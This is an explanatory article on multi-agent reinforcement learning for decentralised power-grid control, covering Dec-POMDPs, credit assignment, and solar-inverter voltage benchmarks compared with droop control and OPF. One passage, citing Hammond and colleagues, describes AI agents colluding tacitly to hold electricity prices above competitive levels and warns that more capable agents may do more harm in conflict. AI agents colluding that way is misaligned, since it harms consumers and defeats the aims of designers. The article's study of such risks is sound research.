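# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for decentralised control of power grids: coordination, communication and emergent cooperation

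## How a power grid becomes a task for many learning agents

A power grid carries electricity from generators to consumers over a network of lines, transformers and switches. A few control rooms used to run it by steering a few large power stations. Grids now also include many smaller devices, such as solar panels, batteries, wind farms and flexible loads, which have many different owners and can change their output or consumption within seconds. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is one proposed way to control these devices together. Each controller is an *agent* that observes part of the grid and uses a *policy*, a rule that turns its observations into actions. The agents learn their policies by trial and error in a shared environment, nearly always a simulator. In operation, each agent acts on its own observations, with or without messages from other agents. Researchers call this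 *decentralised execution*.

The controllers would be easy to train if each could look after its own corner. The physics of the network rules that out.

### What the network has to satisfy

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment because the wires store almost no energy. Alternating current repeatedly reverses direction, and its frequency is practically the same everywhere on an interconnected grid, 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. When consumption exceeds generation, the spinning machines in power stations cover the gap with some of their rotational energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus of generation speeds them up and raises the frequency. A frequency meter at any socket therefore shows whether the whole grid is short of power.

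Voltage is more local and has to stay within limits at every *bus*, a node where lines, generators or loads connect. These limits are stated *per unit* (p.u.), as a fraction of the nominal voltage. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual tolerance as 5%, or 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. Heavy load in the evening can pull the voltage below this range, and strong sun at midday can push it above because solar panels send power back towards the main grid. An *inverter*, the electronic device that connects a solar panel or battery to the alternating-current grid, can counter both effects by injecting or absorbing *reactive power*, which oscillates between source and network without any net transfer of energy.

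Power lines have thermal limits. Too much current heats a line until it sags or is damaged, so protective equipment disconnects it. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for transmission control, simulates this by disconnecting any line that stays over its limit for more than three consecutive five-minute steps. The power it carried then shifts to the remaining lines and may overload those too.

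The most important limit depends on the part of the grid. *Transmission* networks move bulk power over long distances at high voltage, and their lines form a mesh, so operators deal mainly with thermal limits. *Distribution* networks deliver power to homes and businesses. The ones that Wang and colleagues study run at 10 to 24 kilovolts or at 0.23 to 1 kilovolt and branch like a tree, and the first limit they break is often the voltage limit at the far end of a branch.

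In both, one agent's action changes conditions for the others. For a bus $i$, the net reactive power that its devices inject obeys

$$q_i = -v_i^2\sum_{j} b_{ij} + v_i\sum_{j} v_j\,(g_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij} + b_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij}),$$

where the sums run over the neighbouring buses $j$, $v$ is the size of the voltage, $\theta_{ij}$ the difference in phase angle between the two buses, and $g_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ describe the line between them. A similar equation holds for active power, the kind that does work. Only neighbours appear in the equation for bus $i$. But if an inverter changes $q_i$, the voltage $v_i$ moves, and $v_i$ also appears in each neighbour's equation, so the neighbours' voltages move, and then those of their neighbours. The effect fades with distance without stopping at any ownership boundary. In a meshed transmission network, power also divides among all the parallel paths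 between two points, so a generator that cuts its output in one region changes the load on lines in another.

Engineers already use *optimal power flow* (OPF), a central optimisation that computes the best settings for the whole network from a full model, and *droop control*, a fixed local rule that changes a device's output in proportion to a measured deviation. Wang and colleagues object that OPF needs an exact model and takes too long to follow rapid changes. Droop control is fast and needs no communication, but it ignores the rest of the network. Learned agents are meant to combine the speed of a local rule with some of the quality of the central solution. Wang and colleagues see an advantage in MARL because it needs no exact system model. That is true of the learning algorithm, but the simulator in which the agents learn still contains a model of the grid that someone had to build.

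### Learning by reward

In single-agent reinforcement learning, the agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$ and receives a numerical reward $r$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$. The agent's goal is to maximise the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

One family of methods estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. Q-learning, the best-known member, corrects the estimate after every step:

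$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big).$$

Suppose the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the new state is 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The step gives a target value of $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 4.15. The agent's policy is to take the action with the highest estimate and occasionally try another.

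Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Many of these methods add a second network, the *critic*, which estimates the expected outcome; the policy network is then called the *actor*.

### The shared task as a Dec-POMDP

When several agents share one reward and each observes only part of the state, the standard model is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) bases its whole treatment on this model. Formally, it is a tuple $\langle \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}_i\}, T, R, \{\mathcal{O}_i\}, \Omega, \mathcal{H}, \gamma\rangle$. Wang and colleagues model solar inverters on a distribution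 network as a Dec-POMDP, roughly as follows.

| Part | Meaning | With solar inverters |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{I}$ | the agents | one per inverter |
| $\mathcal{S}$ | states of the environment | loads, solar output, reactive power and voltages across the network |
| $\mathcal{A}_i$ | actions of agent $i$ | how much of its available reactive power to inject or absorb |
| $T$ | probability of each next state | the solution of the power-flow equations, then a random change in load |
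| $R$ | the one reward for the team | a penalty for voltage deviations and for reactive power used |
| $\mathcal{O}_i$ | observations of agent $i$ | measurements from its own region |
| $\Omega$ | probability of each observation | sensor error |
| $\mathcal{H}, \gamma$ | number of steps, discount | how long an episode runs, how much later steps count |

A solution is a set of policies, one per agent, that together achieve

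$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\ \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\mathcal{H}-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big),\qquad a_{i,t}\sim\pi_i(\cdot\mid h_{i,t}).$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the joint action of all agents, and $h_{i,t}$ is the history of agent $i$'s own observations and actions. Agents use the history because a single reading may leave the state ambiguous. For example, the same low voltage can occur while the load is climbing or just after a cloud has passed. Policies that use only the latest observation are common because they are simpler, but Amato warns that they can be arbitrarily worse.

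Restricting each agent to its local history makes the problem very hard. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, then over three steps each agent must choose an action for seven possible histories, which gives $2^7 = 128$ policies per agent and 16,384 joint policies. Over five steps, the number of joint policies is $2^{62}$, or about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$. Finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete, which essentially means that the worst-case computation time grows as an exponential of an exponential. A single controller that receives every agent's observations avoids this restriction but must choose among a very large number of joint actions, about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ for forty inverters with three settings each. Researchers therefore settle for learned policies that are good but not proven to be the best.

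### Two agents and one overloaded line

The simplest interesting case involves no history or sensor error. A line with a limit of 100 megawatts (MW) carries 110 MW. Two identical wind farms feed it, each controlled by its own agent, and either agent can remove exactly 10 MW from the line by cutting its farm's output. If neither cuts, the line stays overloaded. If both cut, the line carries 90 MW and the grid has to replace 20 MW from elsewhere instead of 10 MW. The team receives a reward of 1 if exactly one agent cuts and 0 otherwise.

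Both agents observe the same overload and have the same information. If each cuts independently with probability $p$, exactly one does so with probability

$$2p(1-p),$$

which reaches its maximum of one half at $p = 1/2$. A quarter of the time neither cuts, and a quarter of the time both do. More agents make it worse: with ten, the best choice is $p = 1/10$, and exactly one acts in about 39% of cases. Repetition helps where time allows. Three attempts at $p = 1/2$ include a success seven times out of eight, provided that the agents can undo a wrong move before the protection trips the line.

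Both agents have the skill and the grid information they need, but they cannot tell which of two perfect solutions they are playing: A cuts and B waits, or B cuts and A waits. If B cuts half the time, cutting and waiting have the same expected value for A. Amato notes more generally that agents learning individual values may be unable to choose well even when those values are correct, because the values do not show which actions work well together.

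One message solves the problem. If A announces that it will cut and B waits, the probability of success rises from one half to one. A fixed rule that the wind farm with the lower number always goes first achieves the same result without a message. Messaging also needs a rule for simultaneous announcements, since two agents that announce at the same instant face the original problem again.

### Learning at the same time

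The simplest way for agents to try to learn such a rule is *independent learning*, where every agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. This needs no central computer and works with any number of agents. However, because the other agents are learning too, the values each agent is trying to estimate keep changing. If B cuts in 20% of cases while A gathers experience, cutting is worth 0.8 to A. But if B has meanwhile learned to cut in 80% of cases, the true value is 0.2, even though the line, its limit and the wind have not changed. Deep-learning methods often train on stored past experience, which worsens the problem, and Amato notes that early independent learners did better with that storage switched off.

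It is not yet known which assumptions would guarantee that independent Q-learning converges. But agents that use policy gradients converge to a local optimum, where no small change improves the team's objective, if they all update at the same time on the same events. Their separate updates then add up to the gradient of that objective.

Suppose wind farm A cuts its output with probability $p$ and wind farm B with probability $q$. The expected reward is $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to $p$ is $1-2q$. If B cuts slightly less than half the time, A gains by cutting more, which makes it better for B to cut less, until A always cuts and B never does. When both probabilities are exactly one half, the slope is zero, and only chance differences in the agents' experience move them off that point. The resulting division of labour is *emergent behaviour*, a joint pattern that arises from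 training and that nobody programmed into either agent. However, if the agents run copies of one network (*parameter sharing*) on identical inputs, $p$ always equals $q$ and they stay stuck at one half. Parameter sharing is common because it saves training effort, and the usual fix is to give each copy its own index number as an extra input.

Most current work goes beyond independent learning and uses *centralised training with decentralised execution* (CTDE). During training in the simulator, the algorithm may use information that no agent will have in operation, such as the full state of the grid or every agent's observations and actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats CTDE as a design principle that covers many algorithms. In a typical version, each actor sees only local observations while a central critic evaluates the joint action. The critic can safely use central information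 because, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the agents do not need the critic after training.

Giving a critic every agent's data does not always help. Amato points to theory and experiments in which central critics perform about the same as local ones, and sometimes worse, because the extra data makes the critic harder to learn and its updates noisier. A critic that sees the true state but ignores the agents' histories can be wrong, because it cannot value an action taken only to gather information.

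A central critic can also help with *credit assignment*, the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result. When forty inverters receive one reward, thirty-nine may have done well and one badly, and the number is the same for all of them. An old answer, difference rewards, pays each agent the team's reward minus what the team would have earned without it. COMA, a method from 2018, estimates something similar with a learned critic. It compares the value of what happened with the average over the agent's own alternatives, and it holds the other agents' actions fixed:

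$$A_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'_i}\pi_i(a'_i\mid h_i)\,Q(\mathbf{h},a'_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i}).$$

Suppose each wind farm cuts with probability 1/2, and both happen to cut. The reward is 0. Had A waited, it would have been 1, so the average over A's options is 1/2 and A's score for cutting is −1/2. B gets the same score. Each cut was unnecessary given the other, but if both agents adjust fully to their scores, both will wait next time. The scores are more useful when only one farm cuts, because the agent that cut gets +1/2 for cutting and the agent that waited gets +1/2 for waiting. Good credit assignment therefore reinforces a division of labour once the agents have reached one by chance.

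Other CTDE methods avoid the question of blame by splitting the team's value into individual parts. The simplest, value decomposition networks, assumes that the team's value is the sum of one number per agent, which depends on that agent's action. The overloaded line violates this assumption. With two agents and two actions, there are four individual numbers. The two good combinations (one agent cuts, the other waits) use each number once, and so do the two bad ones (both cut or both wait), so the two pairs would need the same total. The true totals are 2 for the good pair and 0 for the bad pair. The agents may still learn a good combination from the approximation, but a sum cannot represent how the value of one agent's action depends on what the other does.

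*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) and *multi-agent PPO* (MAPPO) recur throughout the literature on grids. PPO is an actor-critic method that prevents overly large policy changes. After a batch of experience, it removes any incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band around 1. With a band of 20%, if an action that worked well had probability 0.5, raising it beyond 0.6 brings no further gain. MAPPO gives each agent a PPO actor and trains all of them with a central critic. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reported strong results for MAPPO with little tuning in four test environments, including StarCraft and the card game Hanabi, none of which involved electricity. Amato adds that a version with purely local value estimates typically performs about as well.

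### Three things that go by the name of communication

Papers on grid control often say that agents communicate, or that they do not, and mean different things by it.

*Training information* is what the algorithm shares during learning, such as the input of a central critic. It requires a good simulator but no data link in the field. A *message* is information that one agent sends another during operation. It requires a link that works at that moment, and it can arrive late, get lost or be false. CTDE can be used with or without messages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* allows a deployed agent to use its local observation and, if the designer permits it, communication. Agents can also coordinate without messages by responding to signals they all observe, such as a published price, the time of day or the grid's frequency. This is *implicit cooperation*. For example, when power is short, every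 generator can react to the falling frequency at once without receiving a message.

Amato cites the result that if communication is unrestricted, instantaneous and error-free, agents should share all their observations at every step, which turns the problem back into one of central control. Real links have limits, so researchers working on learned messages study what agents should send, when and to whom.

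Some designs fall between these categories. In the set-up of Wang and colleagues, the agents send one another nothing, but the network's owner collects all measurements within a region and passes them to every inverter there. The "decentralised" controllers therefore still depend on a data link during operation, and any assessment of how such a system behaves in a storm has to include that link.

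By training together, the two wind farms can learn a division of labour that later needs no messages. They can also use messages to divide the work on the spot. This still works when wind farm A is out of service, whereas under a fixed rule that A goes first, B would keep waiting for A. A signal that both observe can help if a rule attaches different roles to it, such as A cutting output in even hours and B in odd ones. Without such a rule, two identical agents would respond to the signal in the same way.

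### When the agents' interests diverge

So far the agents have shared one reward, which makes the setting *cooperative*. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, require cooperative agents to have identical preferences over outcomes, so two agents that each want the same prize for themselves do not qualify. In a *mixed-motive* setting, the agents' interests overlap but are not identical, as is the case for most people who own a battery or a power station. The choice of model can hide these differences. Wang and colleagues assume that homeowners or firms own the inverters, separately from the network, but still give them all one common reward because a safe network is in everyone's interest. This is reasonable as long as the owners don't mind how the work is divided among their inverters.

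Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' objectives and by whether cooperation is desirable. *Miscoordination* is failure despite a common goal, as when both wind farms cut their output. It is more likely when agents are trained separately. In one of their experiments, two language models were trained to make way for emergency vehicles, one by the American convention of pulling right and the other by an Indian convention of pulling left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Two grid operators could have the same problem at their shared border, even if each had trained a sound set of agents.

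*Conflict*, in their broad sense, is any outcome in a mixed-motive setting where one party could be made better off without making another worse off. Suppose the two wind farms have different owners. Cutting output costs an owner 1, and if neither cuts, the line trips and costs each owner 5. Each owner now prefers that the other cut. If they reason alike but cannot coordinate, in equilibrium each cuts with probability 0.8, because not cutting then costs $5 \times 0.2 = 1$ on average, the same as cutting. The line trips in 4% of cases, and in another 64% both cut when one would have been enough. Messages are also less useful than when the agents share a goal and have no reason to lie, because an owner who would rather not cut has an incentive to report that its turbines cannot respond.

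*Collusion* is cooperation that the designers or the public do not want, and it typically harms a third party. Its best-known form in electricity markets is tacit collusion, in which sellers, without any agreement, keep prices above the competitive level by rewarding restraint and punishing undercutting. The physical act can be the same as in the example of the line, where two generators hold back output. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another, but they warn that more capable agents may do more harm in conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives clash with the desired outcome.

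## Solar inverters that hold voltage with local measurements

Using solar inverters to keep a distribution network's voltage within limits is an almost purely cooperative task. Wang and colleagues released an open-source benchmark for it in 2021. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Resources Allocation Optimization* (2025), a survey, lists several later studies that used the benchmark. The benchmark study also tested droop control and optimal power flow (OPF) on the same networks, so its results show whether learned agents improve on these existing methods.

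Wang and colleagues chose voltage control partly because the permitted voltage range is fairly wide and straying outside it usually does limited harm to a distribution network.

The harm can be much greater on a transmission grid. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power in a blackout that did not involve learned agents. The expert panel that investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, found a cascade of overvoltages in which generators disconnected as the voltage rose, and their loss pushed the voltage higher still.

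### The benchmark

The three test networks have 33 buses with 6 solar inverters, 141 buses with 22, and 322 buses with 38, with one agent per inverter. Rated solar output is 2.5 times the rated load on the smallest and largest networks and 4 times on the middle one, so on a sunny day a lot of power flows back towards the main grid.

Each agent observes the loads, solar output and voltages across its region, and the reactive power its inverters supplied in the previous step. The power networks have 4, 9 and 22 regions, with one to four inverters in each region. These local measurements cover more than those for droop control, which needs only the voltage at the inverter's own bus. The policy is a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier readings. All agents share its parameters, and each adds its own index number to the input.

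Every three minutes, agent $i$ chooses a number $a_i$, which sets its reactive power to

$$q_i = a_i\sqrt{s_i^2 - p_i^2}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the active power from the panels and $s_i$ is the inverter's capacity, which has to cover both active and reactive power. The benchmark makes this capacity 20% larger than the panels' maximum output. This leaves room for reactive power of up to 66% of that maximum in full sun and 120% at night. To avoid overloading the network, $a_i$ has to stay between −0.8 and 0.8, or between −0.6 and 0.6 on the 141-bus network. Positive values inject reactive power and negative values absorb it.

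The agents share the reward

$$r = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V} l(v_i) \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|q_i|,\qquad \alpha = 0.1.$$

The first term averages a voltage penalty $l$ over all buses, and the second penalises reactive power as a rough proxy for the energy lost in the lines. Wang and colleagues tried three voltage penalties. L1 is the voltage's distance from 1 p.u., and L2 is the square of that distance. Their own "bowl" penalty is nearly flat inside the permitted band of 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. and steep outside it. If the voltage moves from 1.02 (allowed) to 1.07 (not allowed), L1 rises from 0.02 to 0.07, L2 from 0.0004 to 0.0049, and the bowl from about 0.0009 to 0.045. L1 therefore gives agents an incentive to correct voltages that are already within the band, while L2 gives them only a weak incentive to correct those outside it.

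The simulated days combine three years of 15-minute consumption readings from 232 Portuguese customers with solar data from ten regions in and around Belgium. Wang and colleagues interpolated both data sets to three-minute steps and added random noise. Interpolation smooths out sudden changes, such as the drop in solar output when a cloud passes, so the data are a weak test of the agents' speed, which is the main argument for using them instead of OPF.

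Four of the seven algorithms in the comparison are variants of *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG). Their actor outputs one definite value, such as "absorb 40% of the available reactive power", and the slope of the critic's estimate shows whether a little more or less would be better. IDDPG trains each agent independently, while MADDPG uses a central critic that receives every agent's observations and actions. MATD3 trains two central critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate the value of actions. SQDDPG uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to divide credit among the agents. The other three algorithms are COMA, MAPPO and IPPO, the version of PPO in which agents learn independently.

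### Two inverters on one feeder

A small example shows what these agents have to learn. Suppose a substation at 1 p.u. feeds a single bus over a line with resistance $r$ and reactance $x$. If the bus injects active power $p$ and reactive power $q$, its voltage is approximately $1 + rp + xq$. For a whole branching network, the same approximation is

$$\mathbf{v} = R\mathbf{p} + X\mathbf{q} + \mathbf{1}.$$

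The entry $R_{ij}$ is the total resistance of the lines shared by the paths from bus $i$ and bus $j$ to the substation, and $X_{ij}$ is their total reactance. The formula ignores line losses and assumes voltages stay close to 1.

Take a feeder that runs from the substation to bus 1 and on to bus 2, with $r = x = 0.05$ for each line. Both buses depend on the first line, and bus 2 also depends on the second, so

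$$R = X = \begin{pmatrix}0.05 & 0.05\\ 0.05 & 0.10\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each bus injects 0.5 p.u. of active power from its panels. Without reactive power, the voltages are $1 + 0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 1.05$ at bus 1 and $1 + 0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.10 \times 0.5 = 1.075$ at bus 2. The limit is 1.05, so bus 1 is just acceptable and bus 2 is 0.025 too high.

Agent 2 can fix this alone by absorbing 0.25, since $0.10 \times 0.25 = 0.025$. Agent 1 can also fix it alone, but it has to absorb 0.5 because it shares only the first line with bus 2. If each agent acts as though it were alone, they absorb 0.75 in total, when 0.25 would have been enough, and bus 2 falls to 1.025.

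The excess also wastes energy. A line that carries active power $P$ and reactive power $Q$ loses approximately $r(P^2 + Q^2)$. The reactive power adds 0.00625 to the losses when agent 2 acts alone and 0.03125, five times as much, when both agents act. No split between the two agents gives lower losses than agent 2 acting alone.

How much reactive power each agent should absorb depends on the conditions. If 0.5 is the panels' maximum output and the inverters follow the rules of the 141-bus network, each can absorb at most about 0.20 in full sun. Agent 2 then runs out of capacity, and agent 1 has to absorb about 0.10. Reactive power also has less effect on voltage in real distribution lines, whose resistance is usually well above their reactance. If $x$ were a third of $r$, agent 2 would need to absorb 0.75, far beyond its capacity.

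Droop control does well on this feeder. Suppose each inverter absorbs 0.04 for every 0.01 by which its own voltage exceeds 1. As one inverter lowers the voltage, the other measures a smaller deviation and absorbs less. They settle at about 0.13 for agent 1 and 0.20 for agent 2, with voltages of 1.034 and 1.049. The total of 0.33 is above the minimum of 0.25 but less than half of what two uncoordinated agents use. However, if the inverters update in discrete steps and absorb more than about 0.076 per 0.01, each overcorrects in response to the other and the swings grow. The stability proofs in a later section address this problem.

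### Learned agents against droop control and OPF

Wang and colleagues measured the share of time steps in which every bus stayed within limits and the average power lost in the network. Each cell below gives the share, then the loss in megawatts. The name of a penalty follows each algorithm.

| Controller | 33 buses | 141 buses | 322 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6%, 0.069 | 37.9%, 0.956 | 32.1%, 0.038 |
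| Droop control | 100%, 0.082 | 100%, 1.519 | 99.4%, 0.061 |
| OPF | 100%, 0.056 | 100%, 0.819 | 86.8%, 0.057 |
| Best learned agents for voltage | 97.0%, 0.105 (COMA, L1) | 96.0%, 1.757 (SQDDPG, L1) | 77.7%, 0.070 (MADDPG, L1) |
| MADDPG, bowl | 89.0%, 0.073 | 91.6%, 1.350 | 67.7%, 0.065 |
| MAPPO, bowl | 70.6%, 0.150 | 75.0%, 1.500 | 44.6%, 0.097 |

Droop control regulated voltage better than every learned policy on every network. The share of successful steps is a strict measure, since a step fails if even one bus is outside the band. The best agents on the 322-bus network left only 2.3% of bus voltages out of range on average, but droop control left practically none.

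The learned agents have a narrow advantage over droop control in power losses. MADDPG with the bowl penalty lost about 11% less power than droop control on the two smaller networks. But correcting voltage increases losses, which is why droop control lost more power than no control on all three networks. Part of MADDPG's reduction may therefore come from voltages it failed to correct. The agents that came closest to droop control on voltage all lost more power than it did.

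The comparison is also uncertain because the learned agents' figures come from 10 test episodes and those for the conventional methods from 100. On the 33-bus network, droop control's loss averaged 0.082 MW across episodes with a standard deviation of 0.064 MW, so an 11% difference could come from the choice of days.

OPF shows how much room for improvement there is. On the 141-bus network, it kept every voltage within limits and lost 46% less power than droop control. It also lost less power than no control, because when inverters supply the reactive power that nearby loads need, the network does not have to carry it. OPF did worse on the 322-bus network, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the computational burden. They had hoped MARL would fill this gap, but the best learned agents did worse than OPF there too.

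The comparison favoured the learned agents in that Wang and colleagues tuned the agents' settings by grid search but acknowledge that their slope for droop control may not have been the best. However, droop control had the advantage of running in a fast loop inside the inverter, where it can correct itself many times in the three minutes between a learned agent's decisions. This speed would also help in the field. A learned policy could preserve it by adjusting the loop's settings instead of replacing the loop, and Wang and colleagues suggest combining learning with inner control loops of this kind.

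On summer days, the agents on the two smaller networks handled the midday sun but lost control of the voltage at some buses between 6 p.m. and midnight. On a winter day on the 322-bus network, the voltage at a typical bus with an inverter would have stayed within limits without any control, yet the agents pulled it down almost to the lower limit and increased the losses. One policy has to serve all seasons, and Wang and colleagues suspect *relative overgeneralisation*, in which agents settle for actions that work tolerably across many situations and partners and miss better joint actions. An operator would have no obvious way to tell why the inverters were pulling the winter voltage down.

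The choice of penalty mattered about as much as the choice of algorithm. On the 33-bus network, MATD3 kept all voltages within limits 91.6% of the time with L1 and 75.0% with L2. On the 322-bus network, IDDPG did so 36.7% of the time with L1 and 65.9% with L2. When Wang and colleagues took the median over all algorithms, each penalty performed best on one of the three networks, so an engineer cannot know in advance which one will work best.

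MAPPO did little better than idle inverters on the smallest network, despite its strong record in games. The training schedule may explain this, because the PPO methods updated their policies once per 240-step episode, while the DDPG methods updated theirs every 60 steps. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that MAPPO's cautious policy updates are too slow for a fast-changing grid. That is doubtful, because the limit on updates applies during training and does not slow the finished policy.

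### Sharing out the credit

Training is difficult partly because every inverter must learn its own job from one shared reward. In the two-bus feeder, if the team receives 1 for bringing bus 2 within its limit, minus the reactive power used, its reward is 0.75 when only agent 2 acts, 0.5 when only agent 1 acts, 0.25 when both act and 0 when neither does.

If both agents absorb, the shared reward is 0.25, which is better than the 0 for doing nothing, so both may learn to keep absorbing. Difference rewards give agent 1 a score of $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$ and agent 2 a score of $0.25 - 0.5 = -0.25$. As with the two wind farms that both cut their output, both agents learn to stop, and bus 2 returns to 1.075.

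The *Shapley value* avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join the team. Agent 1 adds 0.5 if it joins first and −0.5 if it joins second, so its credit is 0. Agent 2 adds 0.75 if it joins first and −0.25 if it joins second, so its credit is 0.25. The credits add up to the team's reward, and agent 2 gets more because it can do the job more efficiently.

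*Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2024), the doctoral thesis of the benchmark's first author, develops this idea by extending the Shapley value to decisions over time. It argues that the resulting credit is fair because agents that contribute nothing get none and interchangeable agents get equal shares. The theory builds on *convex games*, in which an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. The two inverters violate this condition because they can replace each other. Agent 2 adds 0.75 on its own, but at most 0.25 once agent 1 is on the team, even if the two divide the work perfectly. The Shapley value still exists in such cases, but guarantees that depend on convexity may not hold.

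Computing each agent's average contribution exactly is also impractical, because 38 agents can be ordered in about $5 \times 10^{44}$ ways. SQDDPG instead estimates the average from a sample of orders, 10 in the benchmark. It controlled voltage better than any other learned agents on the 141-bus network. On the 322-bus network with the same L1 penalty, it kept all voltages within limits only 29.6% of the time, compared with 32.1% without any control. Wang identifies a weakness in how SQDDPG approximates contributions and proposes another algorithm, SMFPPO, to address it.

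### Giving the agents a map of the network

In *Stabilizing Voltage in Power Distribution Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Transformer*, a different group (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) improved the results by changing the information the agents' neural networks have about the grid. In the original benchmark, an agent receives its region's measurements as one long list. They argue that this list doesn't show which buses are connected or which matter most.

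Their policy uses a *transformer*, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each input item when processing the others. Each bus is one item, and the first layers combine its information only with that of buses connected to it by a line. A final layer combines the results, using the agent's own bus as the reference point. During training, the policy also learns to predict how many voltages in its region are out of limits. The critic is also a transformer, and it weights the agents relative to one another.

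Wang, Feng and colleagues tested the trained agents on 120 days, ten from each month. In summer, the hardest season, the transformer raised the share of time that voltage stayed within limits from 72.9% to 97.8% for MADDPG on the 141-bus network, and from 54.1% to 89.5% for MATD3 on the 322-bus network. In autumn and winter, the transformer agents reached between 96.7% and 100% on both networks. Without the prediction task, however, the transformer version of MADDPG did little better than the ordinary one.

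This removes much of the original gap but does not show that learned agents have overtaken droop control. The study includes neither droop control nor OPF. Averaged over the four seasons, its best agents achieve about 99% on the 141-bus network and 94% on the 322-bus network. Droop control achieved 100% and 99.4% in the earlier study, which used different test days.

The results also show that reducing reactive power, which the reward uses as a stand-in for line losses, does not always reduce those losses. In summer on the 141-bus network, the transformer agents trained with MADDPG used less than half as much reactive power as the ordinary ones, but line losses were higher, at 1.10 MW instead of 0.91 MW.

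### Training from a household's own meter

All these agents train in a simulator of the whole network, and in operation they receive data from their whole region. In *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation*, Liu, Giraldo and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent can learn from its own meter alone, using a simulated 18-bus low-voltage network. Their agents control batteries and so change the voltage mainly through active power, but the coordination problem is the same as for inverters.

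Each agent pictures the rest of the grid as a single voltage source $E$ behind a single impedance $Z$, a standard simplification known as a Thevenin equivalent. Two successive meter readings of voltage $V$ and current $I$ are enough to estimate the impedance:

$$Z = \frac{V_t - V_{t+1}}{I_{t+1} - I_t}.$$

The agent can then estimate how charging or discharging would change its voltage and can practise on this miniature grid. The estimates become unreliable when the current hardly changes between readings, because the denominator is then close to zero. The raw voltage estimates were sometimes up to 100 times the nominal value. Liu and colleagues added two corrections, the second a neural network trained to reproduce how the real grid responds, and reduced the error to about 2% in most cases, which is still a sizeable part of a 5% tolerance. Training took about a third as long as with a full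 grid model.

Each agent reduced violations when it ran alone, but three running together repeated the mistake from the two-bus feeder. Each had learned to correct the voltage as if no other agent would, so the batteries charged at the same time and drove the voltage below 0.95 p.u.

The first remedy is for neighbouring agents to tell each other their intended actions and estimated voltages. Each then solves a small optimisation problem to adjust its plan. This helped with three agents but failed with six. The second remedy is to multiply every agent's action by a fixed factor, which requires no messages in operation. With six agents, the factor had to be below about 0.4.

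On the feeder, such a factor works while both inverters are running. If each does half of what it would do alone, bus 2 ends up at exactly 1.05. Together they use 0.375 of reactive power, more than the ideal 0.25 but half as much as before. If agent 1 then goes out of service, agent 2 still makes only half the necessary correction, and bus 2 stays at 1.0625. The right factor depends on how many agents are working, which an agent cannot determine from its own meter alone.

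### Newer comparisons with droop control

Learned agents have so far beaten droop control most clearly in *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that places four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads on the 141-bus network. Each agent observes the voltages at its own and neighbouring buses, a brief summary of voltages across the system and the state of its own device. The agents train with IPPO, which was one of the weakest algorithms in the 2021 comparison. This suggests that something other than PPO itself caused IPPO's poor results in that comparison.

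In normal conditions, no bus left the permitted band, which is slightly wider here at 0.94 to 1.06 p.u. The network lost 0.197 MW with the learned agents, 0.203 MW with droop control and 0.205 MW with no control. When Pan and colleagues narrowed the band to 0.96 to 1.04 p.u. without retraining the agents, violations occurred in 4.9 of 48 half-hour steps with the learned agents, 6.0 with droop control and 8.7 with no control. A learned variant that treated the limits as explicit constraints had higher losses and more violations than droop control.

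Losses are consistently lower than under droop control, but only by about 3%, and a better choice of droop slope might account for some of the difference. The test also leaves out high voltage, the problem that prompted this line of research. Voltages never rose above 1 p.u. in any run, even with twice the solar capacity.

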